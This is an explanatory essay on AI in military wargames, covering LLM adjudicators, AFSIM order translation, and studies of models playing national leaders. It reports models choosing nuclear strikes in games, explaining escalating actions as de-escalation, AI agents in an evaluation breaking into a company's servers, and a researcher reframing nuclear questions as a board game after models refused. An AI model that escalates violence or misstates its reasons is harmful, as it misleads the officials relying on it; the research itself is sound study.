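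SAGE can also fill every seat, which lets it play hundreds of games in days. James Miller of APL, a former undersecretary of defense, admitted that this version "loves to go off the rails", but thought even the stranger outcomes could give people something to think about. His colleague Andrew Mara said the aim was to find outliers and recurring patterns that people should consider, rather than "the answer". One odd game in three hundred can be useful if it is worth discussing. A recurring pattern, such as the world war in every WarAgent run, is harder to use because it may come from the model rather than the situation, and playing more games won't reveal which.

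Weller and colleagues ran into this problem with their own game, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo also played the aggressor. Each round, the program sent the model the rules, the scores and the human player's latest cards, and the model had to pick three cards and justify them. Its play remained simplistic, and it often favoured military action even when the situation or its instructions called for something subtler. The team couldn't tell how much of this came from the model and how much from the game, whose rules may have rewarded attacks. Newer models haven't settled the question, judging by the title of League and Dawson's (2026) essay on a game between two AI-played nuclear powers, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know.*

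The same older model did better in smaller roles. After each round it played a journalist in the conflict region and wrote a short article that hinted at the opponent's moves. The player might read about a power cut and have to guess whether it was an accident or sabotage. That is closer to what a real official sees than a display of the enemy's cards, and the scoring did not depend on the article. The model also answered questions about the rules, which players may be too embarrassed to ask a person twice. However, the team could not reliably check that the model understood the rules itself. The team concluded that models should support a game but not control the parts that decide its outcome.

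### From plain English to a physics simulation

Some games require working out whether a missile would reach its target. The US military often does this with the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), software that simulates how weapons, vehicles and sensors perform in a conflict. AFSIM runs quickly once it is set up, but a team of specialists may need a month or more to enter the forces, tactics and terrain. Kelly Diaz of APL told Breaking Defense that after a week of training she still couldn't do anything in it.

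In APL's GenWar, the player types a move in ordinary English, and a language model translates it into inputs for AFSIM. AFSIM rejects inputs that make no sense and calculates the results of the rest. Mara said that this forces the AI to obey the laws of physics, so it can't claim to have "landed 16 aircraft on the moon".

AFSIM checks the physical part of the result. In the Lorrin game, it could calculate whether the frigates would reach the channel by dawn, when their radar would pick up the patrol boats and whether a missile fired from the shore would hit. These answers don't depend on how persuasive the model's prose is, but they are only as accurate as the data on Kasmar's radars and missiles.

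AFSIM doesn't check whether the model interpreted the player's order correctly. Suppose the ministry team types "Escort the tankers, but keep well clear of the patrol boats". The model might translate "well clear" as two nautical miles when the team meant ten. Two miles is a valid input, so AFSIM would accept it and accurately simulate an order the team didn't give. A designer can reduce this risk by showing the players the translated order, in words, before the simulation runs.

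AFSIM has no information about what Kasmar's leaders want either. If the model also plays Kasmar and orders its boats to open fire, the simulation can calculate how many shells hit, but not whether a real government would have given the order. Readers need to judge the order separately from the damage estimate, because a precise estimate can make the order seem equally well founded.

Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes a test in which a language model took over an analyst's usual loop of writing a plan for how the forces will behave, coding it into AFSIM, and working out from the output what performed best. The scenario had two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a person or a model. The laboratory calls the test a clear success. It says it can set up a new scenario in under two weeks, and that planning and running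 a game could eventually take days instead of months. These claims come from the developer and concern speed more than the quality of the model's plans.

The US Air Force is building a similar system, called WarMatrix. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) reports that it was first used in a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026 and involved more than 150 people. Air Force slides describe a system that accepts a commander's intent in natural language, uses physics models to check whether it is feasible, generates outcomes with AFSIM and logs events. For the ministry's misunderstood escort order, the log might be the most valuable feature, since it would let an analyst see afterwards that the frigates had sailed too close because of the translation, not the team's judgement.

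### Sorting the record afterwards

When play ends, someone has to work out what happened and why. In Snow Globe, a user can ask the control program questions, such as "Was a lawyer consulted at any point?", and get answers drawn from the game's history. The user can easily check these answers because the whole record is one ordered text. Large military games, by contrast, leave behind orders, chat messages, simulation output and analysts' notes, often about the same event.

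The US Naval War College tried AI tools on a record of this kind in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, held for the US Pacific Fleet. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) describes more than 700 participants playing 20 hours a day for nine days. Analysts uploaded game data to the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), which the Air Force Wargaming Institute developed and which is also part of WarMatrix. MAGE helped identify findings on the game's research questions during play. The college kept these findings separate from those of its human analysts, then compared the two sets.

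This was a sensible design, because analysts who had seen the machine's list first might have looked mainly for evidence that supported it. Compton and colleagues call the tools "super intelligence" but write that, though improving, they can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools can have difficulty recognizing the operational significance of individual decisions, combining information from different sources and telling important developments from background noise.

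An episode in the Lorrin game shows why this is difficult. At three in the morning, a frigate captain asks in the chat whether he may leave the tankers to help a fishing boat. The order log shows a change of course, and forty minutes later the simulation records a collision between a tanker and a patrol boat. A summary might list these as three minor events in separate places. An analyst who understands convoys would see one decision that left the tankers unescorted, and would want to know whether Kasmar had sent the fishing boat.

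The simulation tools at Global 21 also made the record harder to interpret. The college's games usually examine decisions by senior commanders and leave out tactical detail, but a simulation called Virtual Wizard, which helped determine how forces found and tracked some of the ships, needed exact courses, speeds and timings. A few players therefore served as a "Battle Watch" that made these small decisions during the simulation, within the commanders' orders. Analysts then had to separate the Battle Watch's choices from the commanders'. An AI model that summarised the logs without making this distinction could attribute the Battle Watch's choices to the commanders.

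The new tools also required more computing equipment, specialists and space, so AI may not make large games as cheap as hoped. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to fit a game around what their software can process. If a simulation takes an hour, for example, they may be tempted to fit each turn around that hour, even if it doesn't suit the decisions players have to make.

Some of the most useful material from a wargame is recorded only if a person asks for it. Turn Zero lists keeping the awkward moments and separating real insights from artefacts of the game among the jobs for people. A model could summarise in seconds why Kasmar's team sent its patrol boats, but first somebody in the debrief has to notice that the move was odd and ask the team about it.

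## Who rules on a move when no rulebook has the answer?

In the debrief, Kasmar's players can explain why they sent the patrol boats, but not why the third tanker turned back, because the control group decided that. Wargamers use the term adjudication for deciding what a move achieves. The adjudicator can be a person, a rulebook or a language model. Hogan and Brennen used a language model as an adjudicator in Snow Globe, and they call adjudication perhaps the most challenging part of automating an open-ended game.

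A ruling binds every team for the rest of the game, so it also determines the problems they face. If the control group rules that the third tanker docks, the ministry can wait for mediation, but if it rules that the tanker turns back, the ministry spends the next turn dealing with the collision. A minister who later reads the report will see the teams' decisions but may not notice that the control group chose the problems they were responding to.

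### The adjudicator as a player

In *Adjudication*, a 2011 conference talk, Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College says he thinks this problem is much worse in strategy than in tactics. In the easy case, where two ships exchange fire, adjudicators can use physics and the records of many past battles to work out what might happen. They then roll dice to pick one of these outcomes, or choose the one that makes the players face the question the game's sponsor wants answered.

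A new kind of crisis has no such records. Downes-Martin suggests that nobody has ever fought an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. The adjudicators of such a game must decide what could happen, what did happen and how much of it to tell each team. They know no more than the players about how such a conflict would go, so in his words they "decide the rules of the game dynamically from a position of ignorance". If they pick outcomes to suit the sponsor's question, they must also guess how the players will react, which the game was supposed to find out. Downes-Martin (2013), in the journal article *Adjudication*, says that treating adjudicators as "impartial controllers instead of dominant players" is one main cause of unreliable games.

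Control groups often bring in experts to advise them. In his talk, Downes-Martin objects that nobody is an expert on a war that has never happened, and that if the advisers do know more than the players, they should be playing. He also cites psychological research suggesting that incompetent people overrate themselves and that experienced people overestimate how much they control. He probably takes this too far, since someone who has studied Kasmar's coastguard for thirty years knows something useful about its first blockade. But even a modest, well-informed adjudicator has more influence over the game than any of the players.

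If the control group hands its rulings to a language model, the model will have more influence over the game than any player. It has no record of similar crises to learn from either, and its tendencies may be harder to spot than a colleague's. A popular model that overrates frigates could distort games in many ministries, while a retired admiral with the same fault distorts only the games he referees.

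### From tables to judgement

Wargamers have argued about how much freedom to give the referee since the early days of Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's wargame. In the 1820s its umpires used tables and dice to decide what a cannon did to a line of infantry. According to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), many umpires relied on their own judgement instead by the 1870s, because the rules were too slow for real operations. Other countries took up wargaming after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) describes how methods that depended on the game director's judgement became more popular as wargaming spread.

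The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* distinguishes three methods. Rigid adjudication follows fixed rules, as in chess. Free adjudication relies on the adjudicator's professional judgement, as when a judge awards prizes at an art show. Semi-rigid adjudication combines rules with judgement. A panel of several adjudicators can use any of these methods. The control group in the Lorrin game could rule on the third tanker in any of these ways:

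| Method | Ruling on the third tanker |
| --- | --- |
| Rigid | Look up the odds for an escorted tanker against patrol boats, then roll the dice |
| Semi-rigid | Start from the odds in the table, then adjust them because the ambassador told Kasmar the route |
| Free | Ask an experienced naval officer what would happen |
| Panel | Ask several people for the odds separately, then use the middle estimate for the roll |

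Fixed rules leave less room for the adjudicator's bias, but they can't deal with a move their author never imagined. The college often uses free adjudication for operational and strategic games because these depend heavily on expert judgement. It also distinguishes closed adjudication, in which the adjudicators rule alone, from open adjudication, in which the teams meet and settle the result in a guided discussion.

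Rules are hardest to write for the questions that matter most to a foreign ministry. In slides for wargamers, Mouat (2025) suggests estimating weapons' performance from test results and historical analysis, but he classes politics, morale and influence as "unmeasurable". His list of adjudication methods includes "Senior Officer Present", which presumably means the highest-ranking person in the room decides.

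### One set of dice, four referees

Epstein tested how much the method matters when the referee is a language model. He used logs from an exercise about the July 2026 attack in which AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's servers. The exercise had seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, and ran for six one-month turns. Epstein took nine games with 42 actions each, 378 in all. The actions came from a fixed script, and each had a claimed chance of success and a list of pros and cons.

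For each action, the adjudicator sets a difficulty and a modifier. The action passes if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier equals or exceeds the difficulty. Epstein had other adjudicators rule on the same actions and reused every roll from the original games, so if an action passed under one adjudicator and failed under another, the cause was the difficulty or modifier they set.

The exercise's rulebook turns the player's claim into a difficulty:

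difficulty = (100 - claimed percentage) / 5 + 1

A claimed 60 per cent chance gives a target of 40/5 + 1 = 9. Twelve of the die's twenty faces show 9 or more, so without modifiers the action would have the chance the player claimed. Under the rulebook, each pro then adds a point and each con subtracts one, up to three either way, and there is a further adjustment for the player's resources.

In Epstein's example, a player claims 60 per cent, the modifier is +2 and the die shows 10. The total of 12 beats the difficulty of 9, so the action passes. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled on the same action without the rulebook, it set the difficulty at 12 and added no modifier, so the same roll of 10 failed.

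With the +2, any roll of 7 or more passes under the rulebook, a 70 per cent chance. Gemini required at least 12, a 45 per cent chance. The two rulings therefore give different results only on rolls of 7 to 11, which come up a quarter of the time.

Epstein compared the rulebook with three ways of using judge models, which developers also use to score answers in training. Under semi-rigid rulings, a model started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them within limits if it gave a reason. Under free rulings, the model set the difficulty itself and treated the odds the player gave as one more claim to evaluate. The third method was a panel of four models from different companies (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6). Each ruled separately under the free method, and the median of their odds became the action's chance of success.

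The panel had to combine odds because difficulties alone can mislead. For one action, the four models chose difficulties ranging from 11 to 17, but they also added different modifiers. This made their odds closer than the difficulties, at 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent.

### Asking the same model twice

Epstein then had Opus and Gemini rule on all the actions again, with the same dice. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed between runs of the same model:

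| Model | Semi-rigid | Free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In a game of 42 actions, between one and three outcomes changed under semi-rigid rulings, and about six or seven under free ones. Opus changed more outcomes under the free method in all nine games. Gemini did so in six games and changed the same number under both methods in the other three.

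Epstein points out that anyone would expect a model tied to a rulebook to vary less, so the useful result is how much less it varies. The models also did more than copy the rulebook. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 93 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16 per cent, yet Opus was more consistent.

Switching models changed the outcomes only slightly more than rerunning the same model did. Under free rulings, Opus and Gemini gave different outcomes for 17.5 per cent of the actions, while two runs of the same model differed on an average of 14.7 per cent. Under semi-rigid rulings, the figures were 7.7 and 4.4 per cent. Both gaps are about three points, and nine games are too few to confirm either. In this exercise, the amount of freedom the model was given mattered more than which model was used, though a ministry choosing an AI referee would probably compare the companies'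 models first.

### How 40 changes become 8

The panel changed the rulebook's outcome for 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the number of passes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279, which understates how often the two rulings differed.

The single judges also changed far more outcomes than their totals suggest. The Opus figures here come from runs inside Anthropic's agent software:

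| Adjudicator | Passes | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rulebook | 271 | - | - |
| Panel of four | 279 | 24 | 16 |
| Free, Opus | 280 | 28 | 19 |
| Free, Gemini | 251 | 12 | 32 |
| Semi-rigid, Opus | 258 | 3 | 16 |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini | 279 | 13 | 5 |

The total doesn't show the changes that matter to players. Suppose one referee of the Lorrin game lets the tanker through but rules that Kasmar rejects the offer of talks, while another turns the tanker back but lets the talks begin. Both referees have passed one of two actions, but the first game continues with fuel in the harbour and no negotiations, and the second with negotiations and a fuel shortage.

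Some of these changes were probably noise. Epstein estimates that the model's own inconsistency would account for a little over half of the free judges' departures from the rulebook. He ran the panel only once, so nobody knows how many of its 40 changes would recur in a second run.

### Consistent and correct

Epstein's experiment measures how often rulings change, not whether they are right, because the exercise has no correct answers to compare them with. A control group that ruled every tanker sunk would be perfectly consistent, but its rulings would be useless. A free judge's rulings might change more often than a semi-rigid judge's and still be closer to the truth on average.

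Epstein's rulebook is itself open to doubt because it starts from the player's own claim, whereas the rigid tables the Naval War College refers to use data that doesn't depend on what the player says. A player who claims a 90 per cent chance of success begins with that chance and can raise it by thinking of more pros. On average, players claimed 58.5 per cent and the rulebook gave them 74.3 per cent. A model that follows these rules closely will inflate players' chances in the same way. Wargamers at the Naval War College similarly wrote in War on the Rocks that more technology in a game does not necessarily make its analysis more rigorous.

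The experiment doesn't show that people are better referees than the models, because no human umpires ruled on the 378 actions. Human umpires might have reversed themselves at least as often. The models also had less information than a human umpire would. Each received the scenario brief, the action, the player's resources and its own earlier rulings, but not the full state of the game.

The evidence has other limits. *Thumb on the scale* is a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it covers one scenario. Epstein declares that he founded the consultancy that built the exercise and could profit if its methods became popular. He also used Claude to write the analysis scripts and draft the text, although Claude Opus 5 was one of the judges being tested. The second runs came six weeks after the first, so updates to the models may have caused some of the differences.

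The scripted players are perhaps the biggest limitation for anyone who runs real games. They made the same moves whatever the referee decided, which let Epstein attribute each changed outcome to the ruling. Real players would react to the ruling, so if the third tanker turned back in one run and docked in another, the ministry's next move would probably differ, and the two games would soon have little in common. The experiment can't measure how far they would diverge.

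### What a control group can do

The control group can start by giving the adjudicator less to decide. Epstein suggests having a program track everything that can be checked mechanically, such as resources spent and promises kept, so that the adjudicator rules only on the rest. In the Lorrin game, that would leave the control group to decide whether the patrol boats gave way.

It should also write down the main assumptions behind each ruling. *Wargame Pathologies*, a 2004 report that the US research organisation CNA produced with the Naval War College, counts the controllers among a game's participants. Epstein takes from it the problem of the "hand wave", in which events break the game's own rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. Written notes are the remedy. For the third tanker, the note might say "Kasmar's captains will block the channel but won't fire". Kasmar's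 players could then object in the debrief that they had ordered their captains to fire.

A model can easily write notes explaining its rulings, but they need careful reading. Every ruling in Epstein's logs came with a written reason, including those that the same model reversed on a second run. A clear reason helps people challenge a ruling, but it doesn't show that the model would rule the same way again.

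Downes-Martin wants analysts to study the adjudicators as they study the players. He describes a 2009 nuclear wargame, run by the Naval War College and sponsored jointly with US Strategic Command, in which analysts compared the messages players meant to send with the messages their opponents received. They didn't study the adjudicators this way, but he says the design could easily be extended to include them. In the Lorrin game, analysts would ask the control group what it believed about Kasmar and what it expected the collision to make each team do. A model's answers to such questions might not explain its rulings, but analysts can also give it the same move fifty times and count the results, which few human adjudicators would tolerate.

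Using several adjudicators makes it harder for one person's view to dominate. Mouat lists voting and crowdsourcing among the possible methods. In the version Epstein adapted for his panel, everyone estimates the odds independently and reveals their estimate at the same time, so that junior members can't follow the senior officer. In small groups the median decides, which limits the effect of an extreme estimate. Epstein also mentions British defence guidance that recommends rotating adjudicators and comparing several techniques to see where the techniques agree.

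When Epstein removed one of the four models from his panel and took the median again, only 3.8 per cent of outcomes changed, so no single model controlled the results. But models from different companies can make the same mistake, so a ministry would be wise to include some people on its panel. In a separate medical test that Epstein built, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to one question, and an AI auditor agreed with them rather than with the original source.

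The panel was also supposed to signal uncertainty, as the British guidance asks adjudicators to do. Epstein expected its rulings to differ from the rulebook's more often when the four models gave widely different odds, but the difference was small. The panel changed 10.5 per cent of outcomes when the models were far apart and 9.1 per cent when they were close together. Each model could also answer "not sure", which in some of Mouat's voting methods is a sign that a question is important or divisive. No model gave that answer in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 56 per cent. Running the model again seems to be a better test of doubt than asking it how sure it is. If the third tanker docks in one run and turns back in the next, people should make the ruling.

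Finally, the control group can count how many rulings each of its conclusions depends on. The original exercise published four findings. Epstein worked out how many rulings each one rested on and how often it appeared under the different adjudicators, including the second runs:

| Finding | Rulings behind it | Games with the rulebook | Range with AI adjudicators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
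| Outside investigators get access to the laboratory's evidence | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the earlier agents' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators name a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about the next generation of agents changed most. Each time Epstein ran a judge a second time, this finding shifted, upwards once and downwards three times. He suggests that conclusions based on few rulings are easier to overturn, but calls this a hypothesis drawn from four findings. His results fit it only loosely, since the finding based on 11 rulings changed less than the one based on 15.

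Even so, the count takes almost no work to produce, because it is already in the logs, and a reader can use it without knowing anything about the referee. Suppose the Lorrin report concludes that telling Kasmar the convoy's route leads to a collision. If that conclusion depends on the single ruling about the third tanker, the minister should know that before she tells her ambassador to keep the route secret.

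## Do models playing national leaders behave as people would?

The players in Epstein's experiment followed a script, but a language model playing Kasmar's leadership chooses its own moves. Since 2024, researchers have tested models in the roles of presidents, premiers and their advisers. Few of these experiments included human players, and those that did found only partial agreement between models and people. That is weak support for treating a model's moves as a forecast of what Kasmar would do, which the ministry will be tempted to do. The same model can also hold back in one game and launch nuclear weapons in another, so the design of each game matters as much as its result.

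### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that much later work builds on or disputes. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how they tested five off-the-shelf models, meaning models without extra training for the task. Each simulation had eight "nation agents" representing countries with their own identities and histories. It began either in a neutral situation or after an invasion or cyber-attack. For 14 simulated days, the agents chose from 27 preset actions, which ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All five models were prone to sudden escalation. Some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. No people played the same game, so the experiment couldn't show whether human players would have escalated less.

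In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models. Their game, about a US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait, had two moves and no nuclear options. In the first move, players recommended rules of engagement (the conditions under which forces may fire). For each simulated team, a model received a list of the players' backgrounds and usually wrote a discussion among them before stating their decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

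The 2025 CSIS benchmark used a questionnaire instead of a game. Seven models answered questions about its 400 scenarios, producing about 66,000 question-answer pairs. The models differed widely in how readily they recommended escalation, and their answers also depended on which country they were advising.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) follows Rivera's method, with several off-the-shelf models playing against one another in potential future conflict zones, but it examines the legal risk and moral harm in their military decisions rather than escalation. An escalation score can miss both. Two models that each order one air strike might get the same score, even if one targets an empty runway and the other a power station that supplies a hospital.

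### Six models and groups of students

A more recent paper, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compares models with people directly. It uses four crisis simulations that groups of students had played at American universities, about Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group played one government or organisation, and in every round it chose one economic, one security and one political action, with three to six options for each. Six models were given the same briefings and options: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

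In the first round, Gemini and Claude made the same choice as the students in just over half of 63 decisions. Mistral and ChatGPT did so in a little under half, Qwen in 32 per cent and Grok in 25 per cent. With three to six options per decision, random choice would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so four of the models did clearly better than chance. In the second round, of 45 decisions, the models matched the students between 16 per cent and a third of the time, which is about what random choice would achieve.

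Solopova and colleagues suggest that models' choices diverge from people's as a crisis becomes more complex. Their published prompt suggests a simpler cause, because it has the model decide both rounds in one reply, for every country in the crisis. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but a model that followed this prompt would have planned its second round with no information about what the students had done and with access to the plans of both sides in the dispute. A model that played only Kasmar, one turn at a time, might match people more or less closely.

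The first-round figures are also hard to judge because the models' choices in each case were compared with the decision of only one group of students, and nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups would agree about half the time, Gemini and Claude did as well as anyone could expect. The students were not officials, and a real foreign minister might choose differently from both them and the models.

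The models' explanations differed from their actions. Like the students, all six models chose actions in the second round that instructors had rated as more severe than those in the first. Yet their explanations most often appealed to stability and de-escalation, which was the main argument in more than a third of them. They rarely justified an action in openly adversarial terms. The ambassador hopes to discover Kasmar's reasons, so the ministry would learn little from a simulation in which Kasmar tightened the blockade and described this as de-escalation.

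### The 95 per cent

The best-known result comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a preprint from King's College London. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne gave each of the 30 available actions a number, hidden from the models, from -95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

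News reports said that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This figure, which the paper also gives, is the share of games in which at least one side's action reached level 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or higher. Two of the higher levels, 850 and 950, are threats against cities, so a game in which one side made such a threat and nobody fired a nuclear weapon would count as tactical nuclear use. Payne seems to have recorded only three such threats before any nuclear strike, so the definition probably inflates the total by three games at most.

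Accidents also add to the total. When a side chose any nuclear action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with one that was one to three steps more severe. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that accidents never made an action milder. The 21 games included 46 accidents, and the published totals count the results as the models' own behaviour. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that an accident turned into all-out war.

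The 95 per cent is also a share of games rather than actions, so a single nuclear strike is enough for a long game to be included. By the forum post's reading of Payne's data, no model chose level 450 or above in more than 11 per cent of its actions. Even so, Claude reached this level in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring explains at least some of it. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Strikes wore down both sides' forces, but a side that made a concession always lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much. A model trying to win therefore had little reason to concede, whatever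 it might have advised a real government to do.

GPT-5.2's play changed most between games. Without a deadline, it usually held back, and it lost all four of those games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. It reached level 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the briefing says that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, it says that the government faces overthrow and that "all options must be considered". People might also escalate after reading these briefings, but nobody has played these games with human leaders.

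### The same decision in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the crisis to a single move and varied the language of the prompt. A model advises the fictional nation of Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. It picks a number from 0, which means doing nothing, to 10, which means launching nuclear weapons. Its opponent has none and can't retaliate, so a launch always wins. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. Some of the launch rates were:

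| Model | Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Far ahead | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Far behind | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Far behind | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Far ahead | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | Far ahead | 100% | 97% |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Japanese reduced launches only in some of the models that already held back at times in English. Not every language reduced launches. In French and Portuguese, Gemini Pro launched every time, even when Alpha was far ahead.

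In a further test, Sonnet's launch rate depended more on the language it reasoned in than on the language of the prompt. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs. When told to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 per cent. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 per cent. A poor translation can't explain the difference between the first two results, because both used the same English prompt.

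The instruction to reason in English had a large effect too. Without it, Sonnet had launched in only 40 per cent of the same English runs. Adding that one sentence more than doubled the launch rate, so the ministry should try several wordings before drawing any conclusion about how a model would play Kasmar. Two allied ministries that ask the same model the same question in different languages might also get different advice.

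Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore measure how often these models launch in a game that rewards it. An official who asked one of them for real advice on nuclear weapons might get a refusal.

### 380,000 answers and no way to win

In the largest of these experiments, a nuclear benchmark with no score or winner, Jensen and colleagues from CSIS and the company Scale AI had experts write 151 scenarios. About half were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model advised and added or changed sentences about the threat to that country, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for 380,560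 answers in all.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Llama recommended using conventional force more often than any other model, in 26 per cent of its answers.

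The models often contradicted themselves. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers were to prompts that it also answered at least once with a non-nuclear option. An official who asked it only once might think it hawkish or dovish depending on which answer she got.

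However, a model that answers consistently is not necessarily restrained. Gemini gave the same answer five times more often than any other model. It recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than the other models did, though it recommended nuclear use in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The models' answers varied widely by country. With North Korea as the acting state, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. When the acting state was China, for example, a quarter of the explanations in a sample mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Some of it may be stereotype, and Jensen and colleagues say they can't separate the two with their design. If a desk replaced Kasmar's name with that of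 a real country, the change of name alone could make the simulated government more aggressive.

The researchers also checked whether the fixed answer options had constrained the models. They reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14 of those arms control answers, they proposed conditional cooperation. The original options were only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", so some of the recorded refusals may have come from models that would otherwise have offered to cooperate on conditions. No human experts answered the questions, so the benchmark compares the models only with one another.

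### Texts, training or the game?

Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic writers on nuclear strategy, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, wrote mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Scholars have written much less about keeping an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, or about ending a nuclear war after limited use. A model trained on this literature therefore has many more examples of reasoning that leads to a threat than of reasoning that leads away from one. Panda and Reddie suggest that nuclear strategists should now write with future training data in mind.

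Touchent's results give this explanation some support. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and the language has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things exposed to the atomic bombs. When Claude Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs that the prompt hadn't mentioned. But the classics of strategy are probably in every large model's training data, so the texts alone can't explain why, when Alpha was level or ahead in Touchent's English tests, Claude Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did.

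Another possible cause is post-training, the later stage of training, in which developers often reward answers that people rate highly. Payne suggests that raters preferred diplomatic language and that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, until a deadline made restraint equivalent to defeat. He offers this hypothesis mainly to explain why one model held back, though Panda and Reddie describe it as an explanation of why models escalate. The hypothesis would fit the large differences between companies' models, since each company does its own post-training. Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

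League and Dawson proposed a third explanation in War on the Rocks in September 2026, that the goals of a game cause escalation, whatever the model's disposition. They ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

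League and Dawson say that a few runs of each version can't establish this. Even if the first version led to war in half of all games, three runs would all end peacefully one time in eight. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also set no goals at first and had no menu of moves, and they don't know which difference mattered.

The other experiments provide better evidence for their explanation, because GPT-5.2 took part in three of them:

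| Experiment | What the game rewards | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne, no deadline | The more severe action gains territory | Level 450 or above in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, and the leader at the deadline wins | Level 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | A launch wins at once, with no retaliation | 93 to 100% of runs |

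These figures have different units, and the experiments differed in length, wording and settings. Even so, such a wide range for one model is hard to explain by its training alone, which was presumably the same throughout. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI mentions a 2021 study that also suggests training is not the only cause. The study, which came out before language models were common in wargames, found that games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

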